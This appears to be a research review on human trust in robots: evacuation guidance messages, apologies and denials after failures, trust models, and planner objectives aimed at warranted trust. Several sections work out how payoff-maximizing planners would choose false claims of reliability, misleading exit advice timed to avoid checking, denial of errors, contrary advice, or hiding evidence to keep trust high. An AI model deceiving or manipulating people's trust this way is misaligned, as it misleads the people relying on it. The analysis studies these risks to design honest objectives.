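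Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weaker than one about "this time" because next time may never come, while the person is already facing this decision. Memory may also matter. In figures Wagner presents from this line of work, 23% of people followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one, but the gap was smaller in versions with a small survey (33% and 58%).

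The two exits were about equally far away, so the message about the closer exit was not necessarily true, but participants accepted it without checking. A payoff-maximizing planner that knew about the timing effect would send its message just before the person decides, which is also when the person has the least time to check it.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) varied the content of the message but kept its timing fixed. Their simulated robot led people in a figure of eight around office cubicles, then pointed one way in an emergency while a crowd ran the other. The experiment had 240 participants, and the group without a message came from an earlier study.

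| Robot's message in the emergency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Invitation to follow | 22% |
| Invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Invitation, because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
| Invitation, because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

The third message is phrased as an explanation but gives no reason to follow the robot. Nayyar and colleagues conclude that even uninformative explanations increase following, but the difference between 25% and 12% was not statistically significant. Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. The most effective message was again misleading, since both exits were equally distant. In a second experiment, a longer message with more reasons persuaded no more people than a short one (39% and 42%, p = 0.678) and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

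Across the four groups that received a message, 47% of people said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 38% believed it would find an exit quickly. Some of them therefore relied on the robot without expecting it to find an exit quickly.

### A small average effect

Outside evacuations, the evidence on trust repair is mixed. In *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three studies that found a robot's apology repaired trust and three that found it did not. They later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repair with no repair attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repair had a statistically significant effect and that apologies and explanations worked best. But the effect was small, and Esterwood described it as "not practically meaningful".

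A small effect on trust can still have a large effect on behaviour when a person could easily choose either way. Under Chen and colleagues' choice rule for the wine glass, if a person's estimate of the robot's chance of success rises from 70% to 80%, the chance that they let it act rises from 35% to 65%. This may be one reason messages seemed to have a much larger effect than average in the virtual evacuation, where people chose an exit only once.

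Results for denial are especially inconsistent. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that a robot could repair trust in a game by denying a mistake, justifying it or promising to improve. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites work in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair at all. How researchers measure trust may contribute to these disagreements. In the voice study, people's behaviour in the game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default voice, but their questionnaires showed the opposite.

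Trust does not always need repair after a failure. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), reported trust fell over a block of error-free trials and then rose after participants had experienced failures (p = 0.008). Trust dynamics models in which success raises trust and failure lowers it would predict the opposite of both changes.

Further successes can also restore trust without any message. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Slips and lapses, which are errors in carrying out a plan, reduced the robot's perceived reliability more than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. People took some of the mistakes for successes. Successful attempts after a failure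 restored perceived reliability. Trust regained this way stays tied to performance, because a robot that kept failing could not regain it.

### When failures continue

In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert also tested all four kinds of message after repeated failures. According to a University of Michigan announcement republished by Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot co-worker. The university reports that none of the messages fully restored trust after three violations and three attempts at repair. Esterwood concluded that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust.

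People seem to treat a second failure as evidence that a robot is unreliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) studied robots for construction work and found that 90% of participants would give the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63% after two. Those who refused commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks suggested the robot was not yet reliable enough. Some who agreed said that its apology and acknowledgement of the mistake justified one more try.

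The researchers describe these results as limits on trust repair, but lasting distrust is accurate if the robot is unreliable. A person who has seen a robot fail three times has good reason to expect less of it, and a message would have to outweigh that evidence to fully restore their trust.

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot fails again after a promise than after a simpler repair. A robot that succeeds on 75% of tasks has only a 32% chance of completing its next four without a failure, so a promise that the error will not happen again is likely to be broken soon. A planner that looks only one or two tasks ahead would count most of the promise's benefit and little of the later loss of trust.

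A robot that compensates people for a mistake makes no claim about its future behavior. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated people's trust, including through moral violations, and compensation was the most effective response. It increased trust and willingness to collaborate, although compensating for one loss does not make the next less likely.

### Choices and deception

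A robot may also lose people's trust because of something it chose to do. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared trust lost through a partner's error with trust lost through a partner's choice. Explaining an error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness that the study measured, while explaining a choice restored people's view of the partner's ability but not of its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

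An explanation may still help over a longer period. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. The robot gave the explanation during the refusal, which the evacuation results on timing would support.

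Trust is likely to be harder to repair after deception than after an error or a refusal. Robinette and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and others in which participants could invest money with another person, who then returned part of the proceeds. Participants forgave an honest mistake if their partner promised to do better, but they did not forgive intentional deception. An apology without a promise had no effect.

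If robots are similar in this respect, planners that fail on purpose or give contrary advice risk losing trust that later successes may not restore. Falsely denying an error carries the same risk, because people could discover that the robot lied about it.

### Repair messages in a model of hidden trust

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) included repair messages in a model that a planner could use. Participants handled 60 medicine deliveries in an online hospital task. For each delivery, they either let a robot go alone or steered it to the right rooms, and then counted coloured shapes as a stand-in for sorting medicine. A successful autonomous delivery scored 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and a manual one scored 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it sent one of four kinds of message.

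The researchers fitted an input-output hidden Markov model, in which trust is either high or low and each event changes the probability of moving between the two. They estimated these probabilities from the choices of 16 people:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
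| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust but did not help restore it. The long explanation was the best message for restoring trust, but a success by the robot was about twice as likely to restore it. The researchers advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

These estimates are uncertain. Sixteen people made 960 deliveries in total, so even if they had always sent the robot by itself, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. Every failure came with a message, so denial may have protected trust, or the other messages may have lowered it by drawing attention to the robot's fault. Each delivery also used a robot with a different name, so the model describes how a message from one robot affected people's willingness to use the next.

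Another difficulty is that the rewards favored manual delivery. A manual delivery was worth 30 points, while an autonomous one works out to 12.5 on average. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery. People with high trust sent the robot by itself for 100% of simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones, while people with low trust did so about half the time. On these averages, people with high trust earned roughly eight points less per delivery than people with low trust.

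A planner that maximized this score would try to lower trust. After failing in front of a trusting person, it would choose the apology and promise, because that message was followed most often by a loss of trust, whereas a planner that maximized trust would choose denial. The score leaves out the time and effort of steering the robot, and saving these could justify some autonomous deliveries. But the messages that best maintained or restored trust led participants to earn fewer of the points they were told to maximize.

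In one of the long explanations, the robot claimed that a dirty camera had caused the failure, that a staff member had cleaned it, and that the problem would not happen again. The robot's success rate stayed at 75% regardless of which explanation it gave.

### What a message is worth to the planner

In the team payoff formula, a repair message changes the person's prediction *b* but not the robot's reliability *p*. Suppose the robot succeeds with 80% of wine glasses but has just dropped one, and the person now predicts a 60% chance of success. The table gives the payoff for the next glass, calculated with Chen and colleagues' rewards and choice rule.

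| Person's prediction after the message | Lets the robot take the glass | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no effect) | 14% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 (accurate) | 65% | 0.39 |
| 1.0 (certain of success) | 95% | 0.57 |

A message that raises the person's prediction from 0.6 to 0.8, the robot's actual success rate, corrects an error and is worth about 0.30 points to the planner. Raising the prediction further to 1 adds about 0.18 points, even though it creates a new error. If the person would fully believe either message, the planner would therefore choose the false claim that the robot will not drop another glass over the true claim that it succeeds with four glasses in five.

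The calculation assumes that the robot learned nothing about its own ability from the failure. But a dropped glass may give the person evidence about that ability. Suppose they think the robot is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds with 95% of glasses, or a poor one, which succeeds with 65%. They then predict an 80% chance of success. A poor robot is seven times as likely to drop a glass as a good one, so after seeing a failure they should predict about 69%. That is below the 75% at which letting the robot act becomes worthwhile.

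An apology that brought this person's trust back to 80% would restore it fully, which is a success by the usual standard of repair research. But given the evidence the person has, each further attempt would lose the team 0.75 points on average. A planner that assumes the robot's success rate is known would not account for this loss, because it would treat the person's reasonable caution as damage to repair.

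### Messages that carry information

A person can learn about a robot's future reliability from its message only if a more reliable robot is more likely to send it. Suppose a repair would raise a robot's success rate with glasses from 50% to 90%, and the person thinks there is an even chance that the robot has been repaired. They predict a 70% chance of success and should take the glass themselves. If only repaired robots announce a repair, the announcement should raise their prediction to 90%. If every robot announces a repair after every failure, a person who knows this should still predict 70%, and a person who doesn't will overtrust the unrepaired robots.

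The same condition applies to the other messages:

| Message | When it says something about the next attempt |
|---|---|
| Apology | The robot apologizes only for errors it has detected, and detecting them helps it avoid more |
| Denial | The cause really lay outside the robot and is unlikely to recur |
| Promise | The robot promises only when something has changed |
| Explanation | The stated cause is true, and the person can tell when it applies |

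Of the four, a true explanation can do the most to make trust accurate, because it can raise trust in some conditions and lower it in others. If a robot explains that it dropped a glass because the glass was wet, the person has a reason to let it take the dry glasses but not the wet ones. The same explanation would be harmful if the robot drops dry glasses just as often. If the robot expresses regret after every failure, the person may feel better about working with it, but the regret doesn't help them decide who should take the next glass.

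Few of these experiments can separate the two effects, because they measured how much people trusted or relied on the robot, not whether that trust was accurate. In the virtual evacuations, the robot's exit was about as far away as the alternative, so following the robot was neither right nor wrong. The delivery study set the robot's success rate and could have compared people's expectations with that rate, but it measured trust on a scale from 1 to 10 instead. Newer work also measures the level of trust rather than its accuracy. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether jokes help after minor errors and backfire after serious ones. They will measure reported trust, its recovery, people's experience of the interaction and their willingness to use the robot again.

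The betting experiment came closest to measuring a prediction. Someone who wants to win and bets on the robot instead of a coin toss must expect the robot to succeed more than half the time. But the bet doesn't show whether they predict a 60% or a 90% chance of success. At the wine glass, someone who predicts 60% would usually stop the robot, while someone who predicts 90% would usually let it continue.

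## Objectives that aim at warranted trust

Maximizing the team payoff does not favor an accurate message over a more persuasive one. Researchers have proposed several ways to include trust directly in the objective. Some reward any increase in trust, even beyond what the robot's reliability warrants. Rewarding accurate trust is harder, because the robot needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability at each task.

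### A bonus for gaining trust

Guo and colleagues proposed a trust-seeking bonus in 2021 to stop their simulated robot from giving contrary advice to people who distrusted it. At site *k*, the planner's reward is

*R*(*k*) = *R*ₘ(*k*) + *λ*(*k*) × [1 if the robot's action raises trust, 0 if not]

where *R*ₘ is the mission reward and *λ*(*k*) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5*k*)). The bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth, so the robot has a reason to build trust early and concentrate on the mission later. The results below are for a robot with accurate sensors that assumed people follow the reverse-psychology model.

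| Initial trust | Person follows | Score and final trust without bonus | Score and final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Disuse | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | −798, 0.60 | −801, 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Disuse | −716, 0.60 | −698, 0.63 |

When initial trust was low and the robot's model of the person was correct, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lost the team 65 points. If the person followed the disuse model instead, the bonus gained the team 46 points, because honest advice works better on such people. The bonus therefore gives some protection against a wrong model. However, a robot that assumed disuse and had no bonus scored −711 when that assumption was right and −878 when it was wrong. Whatever the odds of meeting each kind of person, one of the two robots without a bonus has a better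 average score than the robot with the bonus.

The bonus also left much of the bad advice in place. Under the Beta model, a final trust of 0.22 implies that the robot's advice was right at about four of the 15 sites, and 0.35 implies about eight. Consistently honest advice would have been right at about 11. The size of the bonus helps to explain this. Contrary advice saves the team 18.2 points at a site where trust is 0.2 and the probability of a threat is 80%. The bonus favours honest advice by 18.1 points at the first site, which almost cancels that saving, but by only 12.9 points at the second.

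The bonus does not compare trust with reliability. Final trust was 0.35 whether the robot's sensors were accurate or no better than the intelligence report. In this simulation, only correct advice raised trust, so the robot had to give correct advice to earn the bonus. If other actions could also raise trust, a reward for trust could favour worse behaviour. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, for example, denying a mistake was the best way to keep trust high after a failure.

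### A trust reward with a limited cost

The 2021 bonus has no guaranteed limit on how much mission reward the robot will give up for trust. Guo and colleagues added one in 2023 by using potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state, including the person's trust. When the state changes from *s* to *s*′, the robot receives an extra reward of

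*R*ᵗ = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. The total over *N* rounds is simple, because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

total trust reward = *γ*ᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

This leads to a short proof of the limit. Let V be the expected task reward under a given policy, *π*\* the best policy for the task alone, and *π*′ the best policy once the trust reward is included. Since *π*′ has at least as high a combined total as *π*\*, and both start from the same state,

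V(*π*\*) − V(*π*′) ≤ *γ*ᴺ × [average final Φ under *π*′ − average final Φ under *π*\*]

If the designer chooses Φ so that the right-hand side cannot exceed *ε*, the loss of task reward cannot exceed *ε* either.

To find such a function, Guo and colleagues use the Beta model's record of good experience *a* and bad experience *b*, and set Φ = *ca* + *db*. One more success in place of a failure changes the final potential by *cw*ₛ − *dw*_f, where *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights that the person gives to successes and failures. Making the reward for gaining trust as strong as the limit allows is then a linear program:

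maximize *cw*ₛ − *dw*_f
subject to −*γ*⁻ᴺ*ε*/*N* ≤ *cw*ₛ − *dw*_f ≤ *γ*⁻ᴺ*ε*/*N*

The maximum equals the upper limit, and many pairs of *c* and *d* reach it. Guo and colleagues set *d* to zero, which gives *c* = *γ*⁻ᴺ*ε* / (*Nw*ₛ).

Substituting this solution into the total shows that, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, the trust reward equals *ε* times the share of recommendations that turn out to be correct. The robot is therefore rewarded for good advice. Each correct recommendation adds *ε*/*N* regardless of how much the person trusts the robot, even if they already trust it too much.

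In the simulations, the robot estimated a 6% chance of a threat at the first site, so honest advice was to go without the protective gear. With *ε* = 0, the robot switched to contrary advice when trust fell below about 0.5. It gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels with *ε* = 30, and in most states with *ε* = 300. The table gives approximate switching points, calculated from the published losses for a 15-site mission, ignoring effects on later sites.

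| *ε* | Value of one correct recommendation | Honest advice if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.27 |

The loss of task reward stayed within *ε*. But with *ε* = 300 the guarantee is weak, since the discounted losses for an entire mission of this length come to only about 400 points. Unlike the 2021 bonus, the reward for a correct recommendation grows relative to task reward as the mission goes on, because the planner discounts later task rewards but not this one. At the fifteenth site, it would be equivalent to about 87 points of the site's own task reward. With the 2021 bonus, the robot returned to contrary advice at the end of the mission, but here it would have little reason to do so.

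With the larger reward (*ε* = 300), states with low trust had a higher combined value than states with high trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that the trust reward had come to dominate the total, and that low-trust states offered more opportunity to gain it. The formula produces this effect because it subtracts the potential of the first state, which is larger for a person who starts with more good experience of the robot. But this subtraction is the same for every policy, so it cannot give the robot an incentive to lower trust and then rebuild it. A simpler bonus that rewarded every rise in trust and ignored every fall could create that incentive.

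### Aiming at a target

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends matching people's expectations to a robot's capability instead of maximizing them. Guo and colleagues describe a variant of their reward that could do this. The variant is negative when a step moves trust farther from a target *t*\*, and zero or positive otherwise. In their simulations, they tested only the version that rewards higher trust.

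The linear potential cannot produce this variant, because it favours more successes at every level of trust. The potential Φ = −*γ*⁻ᴺ*ε* × |trust − *t*\*| could come close. By the same cancellation as before, the robot would lose *ε* times the final distance from the target, and the limit on lost task reward would still hold. However, only the final distance would count, so a robot could inflate trust while the person was deciding about the wine glass and correct it just before the end. In the search mission, the only way to lower trust is to give wrong advice, so a robot aiming at a target would sometimes have a reason to give wrong advice also.

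The target also needs a basis in reliability. Chen and colleagues' trust-behaviour model offers one, because it converts a trust level *θ* into a predicted chance of success for each kind of object *j*. Setting that prediction equal to the robot's actual reliability *p*ⱼ and solving for trust gives

*θ*\*ⱼ = [ln(*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)) − *η*ⱼ] / *γ*ⱼ

where *γ*ⱼ and *η*ⱼ are the fitted values for that object. Each kind of object has its own target, and a single level of trust may not meet all of them. A planner could aim at several targets only if it modelled trust separately for each task, as Soh and colleagues did, and had actions that changed trust in one task without changing it in another.

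Using the success rate directly as a target on a trust scale would be a mistake. In the Beta model, a robot that is right 75% of the time would have to be right about 86% of the time to hold trust at 0.75 in someone who weights failures twice as heavily as successes. If the robot could not improve, it would have to meet that target through something other than performance.

Ding and colleagues allow for some error by acting only when the gap between human trust and machine trustworthiness exceeds a threshold. Their chatbot then shows the user a warning and receives a separate prompt, each tailored to whether the user trusts it too much or too little. They recommend a lower threshold where the risks are higher. The method still requires the trust and trustworthiness scores to measure the same thing, and in their experiment the two scores measured different things.

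*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Trust is perfectly calibrated if the person can tell when the AI is right or wrong, and the distance from that ideal is the reward lost through misplaced trust. If a robot succeeds with 80% of wine glasses, a person who never intervenes averages 0.6 points per glass, while one who could foresee every failure would average 2.4. The distance is 1.8 points per glass, even if the person knows the 80% figure exactly. To calculate this distance, the robot would have to know the best decision for each glass, even for those the person took.

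Counting how often people follow the robot would be much easier than measuring whether their trust is warranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers have used agreement with an AI's predictions to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. But a planner with this kind of count as its objective would reward the robot whenever people decided to follow it, even when that decision was bad.

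### Rewarding accurate beliefs

The shopping robot built by Lee and colleagues comes closest to rewarding accurate trust. Their model is the TICC-POMDP, short for Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP. At every step, it compares the person's estimated beliefs about the robot's abilities with the abilities themselves. The reward is the overlap between two probability distributions. When an action can only succeed or fail, the overlap is

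min(*b*, *p*) + min(1 − *b*, 1 − *p*) = 1 − |*b* − *p*|

where *b* is the person's predicted chance of success and *p* is the robot's true one. The reward is highest when the two are equal, and it falls by the same amount for overtrust as for undertrust. Because the robot receives it at every step, inflating trust in the middle of a task has a price, which it would not have if only the final state counted.

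The robot must still do its task, so the result depends on the weight given to accuracy. The following figures come from applying the overlap reward to one wine glass, using Chen and colleagues' rewards and choice rule and a robot that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Points lost if the person's prediction is wrong by 1 | Prediction that gives the highest total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
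| 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.65 or more | 0.80 |

A small weight reduces trust inflation without removing it, and the weight needed to remove it varies from person to person. For the cautious person who counts a broken glass as −18 points, raising the prediction just past 0.86 gains the team 0.6 points with an error of only 0.06, so the weight would have to be at least 10.5.

Lee and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own success rates. The overlap reward measures agreement between the robot's estimate of its own ability and its estimate of the person's belief. If the robot believed that it succeeded with 80% of glasses when the true figure was 60%, the reward would be highest when the person shared its mistake. A robot that is unsure of its own model therefore risks causing overtrust if it treats its best estimate as the truth. The planner can also misjudge people who weigh successes and failures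 unequally.

The experiment tested only part of this. Besides the sweets that the robot could not pick up, the shopping lists included yellow cups, half of them faulty, with marks that showed only under ultraviolet light. The robot picked a good cup 80% of the time, and participants 50%. After each round, participants said whether the robot was better than, worse than, or as good as they were at picking up each item. Their answers became more accurate, but someone who correctly answers "better" for the cups may still think that the robot never picks a faulty one.

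The robot hovered over the sweets as a signal made for this experiment. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues for standard signals of a robot's capabilities and limitations, like traffic signals, so that people would not have to learn new ones for every robot.

### Limits that the planner must respect

Unlike a constraint, a weighted reward lets the planner give up accuracy whenever the task gain is large enough. Yu and colleagues' planner for an automated car uses constraints that set minimum levels for the car's estimate of the driver's trust.

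Each participant took both the planner's routes and the shortest routes to the destination, for two sets of requirements. The planner's routes could pass through up to 20 junctions before the car switched to the shortest way. The planner predicted that it could satisfy the two sets of requirements with probabilities of at most 0.84 and 0.73, and it satisfied them for 18 and 17 of the 21 participants. In the comparison between routes, the planned ones satisfied the requirements 85% of the time and the shortest ones 77.5%. Those percentages correspond to 34 and 31 drives out of 40, so the planned routes may have succeeded in only three more drives. Average trust was 4.60 for the planned routes and 4.39 for the shortest ones.

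The car could meet these minimum levels by choosing roads where it was predicted to perform well, which would raise the driver's opinion of the car without making it more capable. This effect may be limited, since Yu and colleagues observed that watching the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise trust.

A designer could tie a ceiling on trust to the car's reliability by requiring a probability of at most 0.1 that the driver overestimates the car's chance of handling an oncoming truck successfully. This would rule out inflating trust, however much the team stood to gain from it. The planner would need the car's success rate in each kind of incident and a model of what drivers expect in each. It would also need an acceptable way to lower trust. Otherwise, it might meet the ceiling by seeking out incidents that the car handles badly.

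### Choosing how much to show

A planner can also influence trust by changing how much information people receive. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a simulated robot that searches buildings for gunmen and recommends light or heavy armour. The robot has three levels of transparency. At the lowest, it gives only its finding and recommendation. The middle level adds a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors detect, and the highest adds seven thermal images that people can examine.

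The planner treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It estimates trust from whether people follow the robot's recommendation, and workload from how long they take to decide. The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people, who each searched 45 buildings with a robot that was right 70% of the time. Trust in the fitted model is almost the same as reliance, because people with high trust follow the recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time.

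Akash and colleagues set the reward according to whether the person makes a good decision, regardless of whether they follow the robot. Searching takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and someone in light armour who meets gunmen loses another 20 seconds. The calculated average times are:

| Robot recommends | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
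| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Without further information, people should always wear heavy armour. The reward therefore favours low trust when the robot recommends light armour and high trust when it recommends heavy armour, though the robot is equally reliable in both cases. The reward is still the team payoff, with reliability included so the planner can calculate which decision is better. It does not reward an accurate estimate of the robot's 70% success rate.

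Transparency is still a better tool than a staged failure or a reassuring message, because it gives people evidence about the particular building. In most of the situations Akash and colleagues modelled, high transparency was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, which they attribute to people recognizing faulty recommendations. When the robot recommended light armour and its previous recommendation had been right, low transparency was the best way to keep trust high. A planner that maximized trust would have hidden the images in that situation, where following bad advice loses the most time.

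Akash and colleagues then tested three adaptive policies in two experiments, with 100 and 97 usable participants. The policies gave different weights to good decisions and quick ones. The two that gave the most weight to good decisions showed the images when trust was probably very high, while the one that weighted both equally never showed them. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but also the slowest. The adaptive policies fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both decision quality and speed, so their advantage was saving time.

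The planner's model may undervalue the images. It assumes that a person with a given level of trust is equally likely to follow a correct recommendation and a faulty one. In the model, showing an image can therefore improve decisions only by changing the person's overall trust, but the main benefit of an image is to help people recognize which recommendations are wrong.

### Trading trust against influence

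The BAIT controller, which Mun and colleagues built for a car that merges repeatedly into a human driver's lane, includes trust in its cost function without any measure of accuracy. It estimates *φ*, the driver's belief that the car will give way, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then minimizes

*β* × influence cost + (1 − *β*) × trust cost

where *β* sets the balance between the two. The costs are

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2*φ*²
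trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − *φ*)²

H, the entropy of the driver's belief, measures the driver's uncertainty. It is 1 when *φ* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the driver is certain either way. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure, and the trust cost is low when the driver is confident, especially that the car will yield.

The trust cost depends on how confident the driver is, and its formula has no term for how often the car really yields or how reliably it merges. The formula gives a cost of 0.07 for a driver who is 95% sure that the car will yield, and 0.93 for one who thinks the chances are even. If the car actually yields half the time, the second driver is right but has nearly the highest possible trust cost, while the first is badly mistaken and has one of the lowest. A separate limit on the predicted risk of each manoeuvre accounts for safety.

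Participants trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the purely unpredictable one (p = 0.013), but found it harder to anticipate than the predictable version, with median ratings of 4 and 6 out of 7, respectively. In simulation, Mun and colleagues also tested a car that clearly would *not* yield, and drivers blocked it about as much as they blocked the car that clearly would yield. Uncertainty about the car kept drivers cautious, so in this setting an objective that rewarded accurate beliefs would directly oppose the one that gets the car into the lane.

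### Enough trust, or less need for it

Webb and Hunt propose "satisficing" trust rather than maximizing it. The robot would keep trust good enough for the mission by raising it, lowering it or giving people more control. It could lower trust, for instance, by warning people about its limits.

Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before a mission on when control should change hands. A slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, whereas an unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to return control to a person. After the mission, the team would use its records to simulate what might have happened if the robot had acted differently. Webb and Hunt have not tested this framework in a planner, and some of its inputs are uncertain. In an experiment with 22 participants, each working with two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched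 those of the robot they used most. This correlation does not show whether their trust was accurate.

Aiming for sufficient trust guards against inflation only if the robot's reliability on the task limits how much trust it aims for. In the wine glass example, a person who chooses consistently lets the robot try only if they predict at least a 75% chance of success. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, it can aim for a prediction between 75% and 80%. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, no accurate prediction is high enough, so the robot should leave the glass to the person. A robot that is unsure of its exact success rate would need to set a lower limit, at a rate it is confident it can achieve.

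This rule sometimes loses points under the robot's own reward function. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time can't honestly meet the cautious person's threshold of 86%, so it has to hand over the glass, even though it expects to gain 0.6 points by attempting it. But if that person is right to count a broken glass as −18, the attempt would lose 1.2 points on average.
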